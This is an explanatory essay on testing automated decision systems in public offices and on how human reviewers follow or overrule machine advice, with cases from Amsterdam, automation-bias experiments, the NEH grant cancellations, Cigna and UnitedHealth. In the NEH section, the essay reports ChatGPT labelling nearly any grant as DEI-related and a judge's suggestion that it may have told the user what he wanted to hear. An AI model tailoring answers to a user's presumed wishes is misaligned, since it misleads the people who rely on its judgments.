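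The city changed how much weight each past case had in training, which removed most of the difference. It then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the project in late November.

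People disagree about what the failure proves. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, stresses that Amsterdam followed the recommended practices, spent heavily and still ended up with an unfair and ineffective system. The strongest reading is that no such system can be fair. Lighthouse Reports shows that if two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model that satisfies one common definition of fairness will violate another. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 39.6 per cent of the Dutch were innocent, compared with 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch.

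That conflict would also exist without software. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men. Some of the model's faults were ordinary. More than half of the past cases used to train it were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had probably set the score needed to flag someone too low and could easily have raised it.

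Chance may also explain some of the reversal. If a pilot wrongly flags 100 women and 82 men from groups of equal size, the women's rate is 22 per cent higher. Even if the true rates were equal, nearly one such pilot in five would show a gap at least that large. The results are therefore good evidence that this version of Smart Check should not have continued, but we can infer little from them about how well a better version could perform.

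Another weakness in the pilot's design was that the model screened every application, so the city could not compare it with caseworkers over the same months. Leaving a random third of applications to the caseworkers would have allowed this comparison and exposed fewer people to the model's errors.

### What each kind of test can find

The three cases involved different tests, and each test is blind to certain faults.

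| Test | What the office does | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the system on past cases with known outcomes | Wrong facts, faulty arithmetic, poor accuracy | Errors in the records themselves, changed conditions, people's reactions |
| Parallel running | Runs the system on current cases but doesn't act on the output | Missing data, new kinds of case, disagreements with staff | Anything that happens only after someone acts |
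| Rehearsal | Has staff carry out the plan without the public | Impossible timings, unclear instructions, missing equipment | Crowds, confusion, people who refuse to cooperate |
| Small pilot | Acts on the output for a few people or places | Appeals, repeat applications, real workload | Rare or slow harms, shortages that appear only at full scale |
| Examination by those affected | Shows the finished plan to the people who will live or work with it | Forgotten aims, local obstacles | Harms to people it doesn't ask, faults hidden in the data |

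Replay is the easiest test to run and should usually come first. It should use only information that the office will have in real life, a condition that Ofqual's test could not meet. Replay also compares the system's recommendations with past decisions, including wrong ones. If caseworkers wrongly closed files for years, a system that recommends closing similar files will look accurate.

In the benefits office, parallel running would have shown the software recommending 400 closures while caseworkers kept many of the same files open. That disagreement should have led someone to read the files. Parallel running would not have shown 250 people applying again, because nobody would have lost their benefits during the test. An office can't run a new bus timetable alongside the old one without a second fleet, so it has to rely on rehearsal for physical plans.

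A driver who rehearses a route in an empty bus learns about narrow streets and missing directions, but not how long 50 children take to board. The rehearsal also leaves out children who can't find their new stop, another cause of delay in Louisville. A few volunteers with school bags would make the rehearsal more realistic.

A pilot includes real behaviour, but it can be too small or too well supported to reveal problems. New routes at five schools might run perfectly because the district assigns them its best drivers and brings in others from elsewhere to cover absences. The driver shortage would appear only when every school needed a spare driver on the same day. Pilots can also do harm, so it makes sense to start with tests that don't affect anyone, as Amsterdam did.

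The people affected often notice faults that no measurement covers. In Louisville, 77 per cent of school principals who answered the auditors' survey said they had major concerns when they first saw the routes. For such concerns to help, people need to see a concrete plan while the office still has time to change it. Boston's parents did not see one until after the vote on start times. Some objections come from people who would lose an unfair advantage, so an office can ask for facts that it can check, such as the time a bus is due, separately from opinions about the plan.

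### How many cases to check

When harmful recommendations are rare, a reviewer may read 50 and find nothing wrong because the sample is too small. If a fraction *p* of recommendations is harmful, the chance that *n* random cases contain no harmful one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the office needs to review enough cases to bring that figure down to 5 per cent.

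| Share of recommendations that are harmful | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When a plan harms only a small share of cases, dividing three by that share gives roughly the number of cases a reviewer needs to test for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harm. If the plan harms 1 per cent of cases, that number is 300. A reviewer who tests only 50 has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no harm.

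The calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises every harmful case she sees. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, she needs about 600 cases instead of 300 if she recognises only half of the harmful ones. If she recognises none because her screen leaves out the relevant facts, no sample is large enough.

The cases also have to be random and independent. The first 300 files in the cabinet may all come from one office, and a sample of 300 children on six buses tests only six routes. If the office suspects that a particular group is at risk, it should sample that group separately. Suppose a fault harms one in ten claimants with no fixed address, who make 2 per cent of all claims. The office would need about 1,500 random claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmed claimant, but only 29 if it drew them all from that group.

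Finding one harmful case doesn't measure how common such cases are. One harmful case in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2 per cent. The office should find out what caused the error and then look for other cases with the same cause.

Widespread faults can be found with much smaller samples. If half of a district's routes can't be driven on time, test-driving five routes chosen at random gives a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the faulty routes.

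### Deciding in advance when to stop

By the time a test ends, the office has usually spent money, announced a date and put someone's reputation at stake, so almost any result can seem good enough. A *stopping rule*, written before the test begins, sets the result at which the office will halt or withdraw the plan.

If the benefits office tries 20 of its 400 closures first, it might set a rule to abandon the plan if more than two of those claimants prove to be eligible. If 250 of the 400 closures were wrong, the office would almost certainly stop. If only 2 per cent were wrong, it would stop by bad luck less than once in 100 trials. Without a rule, a manager who sees four eligible people come back can persuade herself that 16 correct closures out of 20 is good enough.

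Fixing the rule beforehand also prevents an office from repeating a test until it passes. Suppose a new system is no better than the old one, and each month's figures have a 5 per cent chance of making it look clearly better by luck. An office that keeps extending its pilot until it gets a good month has a 46 per cent chance of getting one within a year. The rule should therefore state how long the pilot lasts and how many cases it includes. Amsterdam had set out its aims before its pilot began, so when the pilot produced more investigations and no better results, the city could judge it against those aims.

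The rule can't cover every harm, so someone should have the power to stop the test at once if a serious, unexpected one appears. An unexpected benefit should carry less weight, because in a long list of figures at least one will usually have improved by chance. Some harms will appear only in full use, and finding them requires monitoring after the launch.

A stopping rule also needs an alternative that still works. Ofqual could fall back on the schools' own grades. The audit found that Jefferson County had no backup plan when AlphaRoute's routes arrived late. By then it had promised families new schools and start times that the old routes could not serve. The decision to stop had to come before those promises, probably in March 2023, when the board voted on the start times. The board should have had a set of routes that someone had already tried to drive by the time of that vote.

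## How people respond to a machine's advice

A system that passes every test will still get some cases wrong, and most offices rely on a person to catch those errors. But some people accept the machine's advice when it is wrong, and others reject it when it is right, so a review can leave an office with more errors than it had before.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of *commission* when she acts on wrong advice, for instance by refusing a claim because the software misread a payslip. She makes an error of *omission* when she fails to act because she got no warning, for instance by paying a fraudulent claim that the software didn't flag. An office can find errors of commission by rereading the files in which she agreed with the software. Errors of omission are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to reopen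 an unflagged case.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half of the students had a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended actions. They knew that the computer was usually right and that the gauges were always right. When the computer missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

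Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75 per cent shut down the engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

Following a tool that is usually right can be sensible. A reviewer might decide 90 per cent of claims correctly on her own, while her software decides 98 per cent correctly. If each claim needs a yes or a no and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 116 of every 1,000 claims. The software will be right on 98 of those and wrong on 18. If she knows nothing else about these claims, she should follow the software, even though this will lead her into 18 mistakes she would not have made alone.

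The reviewer's trust becomes automation bias when evidence against the advice is available to her. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the reviewer never looks at that evidence, from a strong form, in which she looks at it and follows the machine anyway. A reviewer who never opens the payslip needs a reason to open it, but showing the payslip again won't help one who reads the word "monthly" and still approves the refusal. She needs more confidence in her own judgement.

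### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

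| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The table compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which diagnostic accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with no advice.

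A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a working AI model. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model's help. Without a time limit, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

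Laboratories need to know whether the figure is below 25 per cent, because one common DNA test is unreliable below that level. Judged by this threshold, the AI predictions did slightly more harm than good. Participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This probably understates how often experts give in to bad advice, since the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right. But people don't always give the same estimate twice, so in some of the 38 cases the answer might have changed without any AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without it.

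Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a trial with ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

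Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the flawed advice was wrong in only half of the cases, the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large.

People without medical training seem to have trouble spotting bad medical advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers that doctors or a language model had written to medical questions. Participants often found inaccurate AI answers trustworthy and said they would probably follow them. These were stated intentions, so we can't tell how many people would have followed the advice.

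### Who follows and who resists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment's full results are less discouraging about the effect of effort than this summary implies.

In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen all the figures but presented them as an AI system's output. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent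 compared with 66 per cent for the others.

People's attitudes mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with the least favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A small bonus for the best performers made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. First impressions may therefore matter less than was assumed in the design of the mammogram study.

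Accuracy varied most with the kind of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors when they had to apply the reporting rules to spot them. Vigilance is not much use to a reviewer who doesn't know the rule that a recommendation breaks. For one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and 79 per cent of participants rejected it.

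*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the other group did so in 9.0 per cent.

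The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but skill seems at least as likely. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, but timing could also have contributed, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many news reports of AI mistakes.

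Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer. It counts correct advice as rejected whenever a participant didn't switch answers, and the number of trials it covers is about the number in which the AI gave any advice.

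How closely an experiment resembles real work also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others used online workers with no stake in the outcome. This suggests that laboratory figures overstate the problem among professionals, although the mammogram study tested specialists on a familiar task and found one of the largest effects.

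### When people overrule the machine

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in public administration and didn't find it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three Dutch experiments in which people made a staffing decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

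In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped the tax authorities wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The results don't show that officials check advice carefully, since people can also trust an expert too much.

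Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide better evidence that people can resist a machine's bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how these workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They see a risk score for each report, but a technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to check the score against.

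*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to dramatic events. The study counts only misconduct before trial, so judges who were also pursuing other goals may look worse than they were (omitted payoff bias).

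Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

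In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people can worsen these decisions because they want to contribute something to a decision they are responsible for, underestimate how accurate the system is, and dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person.

People can also lose the benefit of good advice without consciously rejecting it. In a trial with 50 doctors, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked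 without it. However, these were written cases in which someone had already gathered and ordered the facts, which a doctor with a real patient has to do first.

### Calculating what a review adds

An office has to judge a review by both the errors the reviewer removes and the errors she adds. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If a reviewer corrects 40 of them but also overrides 45 correct recommendations, the total rises from 100 to 105.

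She caught 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrode 5 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations. The table shows the same reviewer's results with better and worse systems.

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

With these rates, her review reduces errors only if the system gets more than about 11 per cent of cases wrong. With the best system in the table, she triples the number of errors. In practice she might trust the system more as it improved and override it less often, but then she would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

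For a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. The reviewer above was right in 40 of her 85 overrides, or 47 per cent. An office can estimate this share by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of overridden cases without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. Checking a sample of cases where she accepted the recommendation in the same way will show errors she missed.

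An office shouldn't rank individual reviewers on only a few cases. A reviewer who is right in seven overrides out of ten may look like a good judge, but someone who overrode at random would do at least that well about 17 per cent of the time.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Perhaps the 40 errors she caught were wrongful refusals, and the 45 she added were wrongful payments that the office can recover. If one wrongful refusal does as much harm as five wrongful payments, she prevented harm equal to 200 wrongful payments and caused harm equal to 45. The review is then well worth having, even though the total number of errors rose.

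The office can also limit the review to cases where the system is weakest. If it can identify 200 cases that contain 60 of the 100 errors, the same reviewer will catch 24 errors and add 7. The total falls to 83, which is lower than if she reviewed every case or none, and the review takes a fifth of the time needed for every case. The cases she no longer sees contain 40 errors, so the office should keep checking a small random sample of them.

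### Deciding before seeing the advice

One common remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. She then has to look at the evidence, and she can't mistake the software's recommendation for her own conclusion.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how 19 veterinary radiologists responded to an AI's advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Recording an answer did not lengthen the task, probably because the radiologists had to examine the image either way.

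In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting advice, such as having them decide first or making them wait for the recommendation. These methods made the 199 participants less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the methods mainly helped those who enjoy demanding mental work. An office that introduces such a step will probably get complaints, and if staff must decide first, some may enter any answer just to see the recommendation.

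Reviewers who decide a case before seeing the machine's advice agree less often with good advice as well as bad, so this approach suits a system that makes many errors better than one that makes few. If each benefits claim takes two hours, staff would need 2,000 hours to decide 1,000 claims this way, which would remove most of the reason for having the software. A random sample of 50 claims would take 100 hours. It would protect only those claimants, but it would also show how often staff and software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

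### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations often fail to help reviewers tell good advice from bad. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while badly wrong ones made it collapse. In some conditions, the screen also marked the patient data relevant to the prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the marked data didn't support it, but participants largely ignored the data and followed the prediction, which the designers had displayed far more prominently, as a solid red bar.

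The review of medical education also concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation of a wrong answer may sound reasonable even when nobody designed the advice to persuade.

However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed patients about 12 per cent more accurately than those without its help, and about 7 per cent more accurately than those who saw only its diagnosis. These figures are for overall accuracy, so the gains may come more from doctors accepting good advice than from their rejecting bad advice.

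The useful explanations are probably those that make checking quicker. If the explanation is "Income too high, based on the payslip of 14 March, read as weekly pay", a caseworker can check it in ten seconds. "Income pattern inconsistent with eligibility" sounds equally informed but gives her nothing to look up.

A system can also display a confidence level with each recommendation. This helps only if readers pay attention to the level and it is accurate, so that about 90 in every 100 recommendations marked "90 per cent" turn out to be right. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Among members of the public, the description made almost no difference.

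Another option is to show no recommendation when the system is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. They were right 66 per cent of the time without AI and 56 per cent of the time with inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians so, accuracy recovered to 64 per cent. But the clinicians missed 18 per cent more diagnoses and 35 per cent more treatments than when they had no AI. They may have made these errors of omission because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message such as "not assessed: decide this case from the file" might reduce the risk, but an office would have to test it.

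### Training and drills

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. The doctors who had 20 hours of AI training still lost accuracy when the model's advice was wrong, so a course alone is weak protection. However, the trial had no untrained group, and the doctors might have done even worse without the course.

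Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. The benefits office could mix 20 recommendations it knows are wrong into a month's ordinary ones, then withdraw any approved by a reviewer before they take effect. A reviewer who catches eight has an estimated catch rate of 40 per cent, but with so few cases her true rate could be from about 20 to 65 per cent.

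If every planted recommendation is wrong, staff will learn that they can improve their score by rejecting more of them. The office should therefore include correct recommendations that look odd, such as a large back payment the claimant really is owed. It should also plant some files that the software ought to have flagged but didn't, since ordinary training seems to help least with those. Each drill takes staff time, and reviewers will probably resent it less if they know about the drills in advance and can see their results afterwards.

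## Giving reviewers the means to say no

Drills and training can make a reviewer better at noticing a wrong recommendation, but to stop it she also needs information, time, authority and freedom from penalty. A caseworker who knows to look for the word "monthly" on a payslip will prevent a wrongful refusal only if the payslip is in the file, she has time to open it, her decision can halt the refusal, and nobody marks her down for disagreeing with the software. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, gives a similar list of what an overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions.

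Fully meeting one condition rarely makes up for lacking another. A reviewer with unlimited time but no authority can write a well-informed complaint but can't reject the recommendation, which is roughly what happened at an American grants agency in 2025.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for books, archives, museum exhibitions and research. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled within three days. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful. Her account draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it shows much more of the NEH review than outsiders could see of the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

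The NEH normally takes great care over its grants. Outside experts read each proposal, staff make a recommendation, a council of 26 private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants in about two decades there, and the ones he remembered involved people who had broken the terms of their award.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". For each grant awarded since January 2021, NEH staff rated the connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties from DOGE, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as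 "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants".

Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No". He did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the experts' reviews or the projects' websites.

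If the question is whether something relates to diversity "at all", the answer is yes for almost anything in the humanities. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum of decorative metalwork, on the grounds that explaining the craft's history promotes "understanding and inclusivity in the field", and for recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that they share cultural heritage. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and nobody could identify why. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that the user wanted a yes. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the words "at all" could explain most of these answers on their own.

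Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, was the person with the legal power to reject the list. Fox and Cavanaugh gave him spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of its entries. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

McDonald could see that some of the reasons were bad even without knowing where they came from. One grant would have paid for a way to digitise old medical books with paper flaps that readers lift. The stated reason for cancelling it was that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald agreed under questioning that this mischaracterised the grant. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". But in the same email he conceded that "it's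 your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox carried out most of the cancellations on 2 April.

McDonald was also under pressure. On 31 March Fox had written to him about "pressure from the top" and said that DOGE would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh admitted in testimony that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

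All four conditions were missing to some degree, but authority mattered most. McDonald had enough information to object to some of the cancellations, found the time to do so, and risked angering people who claimed to speak for the White House. His objection changed nothing because the people who received it had already taken over the decision.

The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". She did not believe he had made the decision, partly because he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

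The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon also rejected this argument, saying that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for ending it.

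The ruling rests on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing grant holders for viewpoints the administration disliked. They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Finally, DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end, because Congress had given power over grants to the NEH's chair. Congress had also told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, but under DOGE's objective this counted against a grant.

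Broad cancellation was partly intended, so a careless prompt doesn't fully explain the loss of good projects. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants" on the day they met, before the final lists existed. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". Wolfson said that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

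McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants with a DEI label, but more than 340 others were cancelled without one, so a "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection. A careful definition of DEI would have produced fewer absurd reasons, but perhaps not saved many more grants. The case is strong evidence of what happens to a reviewer without authority, but weaker evidence that the vague wording decided who lost money.

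The ruling may not be final. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 6 July 2026, and lists the case as ongoing in late August. The scholarly societies that sued have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the NEH has begun restoring grants.

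Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to hear a related case from California. That leaves in place a preliminary ruling that protects $59 million in grants from the NEH and the National Science Foundation. The refusal doesn't settle the New York appeal, because it isn't a decision on the merits.

### Reviews that reward agreement

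McDonald objected and was overruled. In most offices, the conditions of the job discourage reviewers from objecting at all, so the people who set those conditions may never have to overrule anyone.

Reviewers most obviously need time to examine a recommendation. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described how the American health insurer handled certain claims. Software checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. It sent mismatches to a company doctor, who could sign the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

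At 1.2 seconds per claim, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours. The doctors had medical training and the authority to approve payment, but they had little time to use either.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Whether the software was AI doesn't affect the argument, since a doctor who approves a batch unread will miss errors from a simple list as easily as errors from a complicated model. Reviewing claims after treatment does limit the harm, although a patient may still receive a bill.

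Penalties can discourage reviewers from rejecting a recommendation even when they have the time and the facts to judge it. NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need to stay in a rehabilitation centre. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the tool's prediction, and later within 1 per cent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target is an average over many patients, a case manager who gives one patient two extra days has to cut two days from other patients' stays.

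Families of patients sued UnitedHealth that month. They allege that the company disciplined or fired staff who departed from the predictions, and that more than 90 per cent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care planning and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. At that point, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

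Even if 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, that is not the tool's error rate, because the families also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If 10,000 patients received denials, 20 would appeal and 18 would succeed. We would know little about the other 9,980, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

Poland's job centres show how rarely staff might overrule software when nothing encourages them to. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their interview answers, and the profile determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, later gave reasons including lack of time, fear of repercussions from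 superiors and a belief that the process was objective.

The low override rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will override it once in 100. A Polish clerk who disagreed could also have recorded an answer differently during the interview, which would have changed the profile without counting as an override. A blind check of a sample by experienced staff would help tell these explanations apart. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme in 2018, holding that its rules belonged in an act of parliament, and the government abandoned it in 2019.

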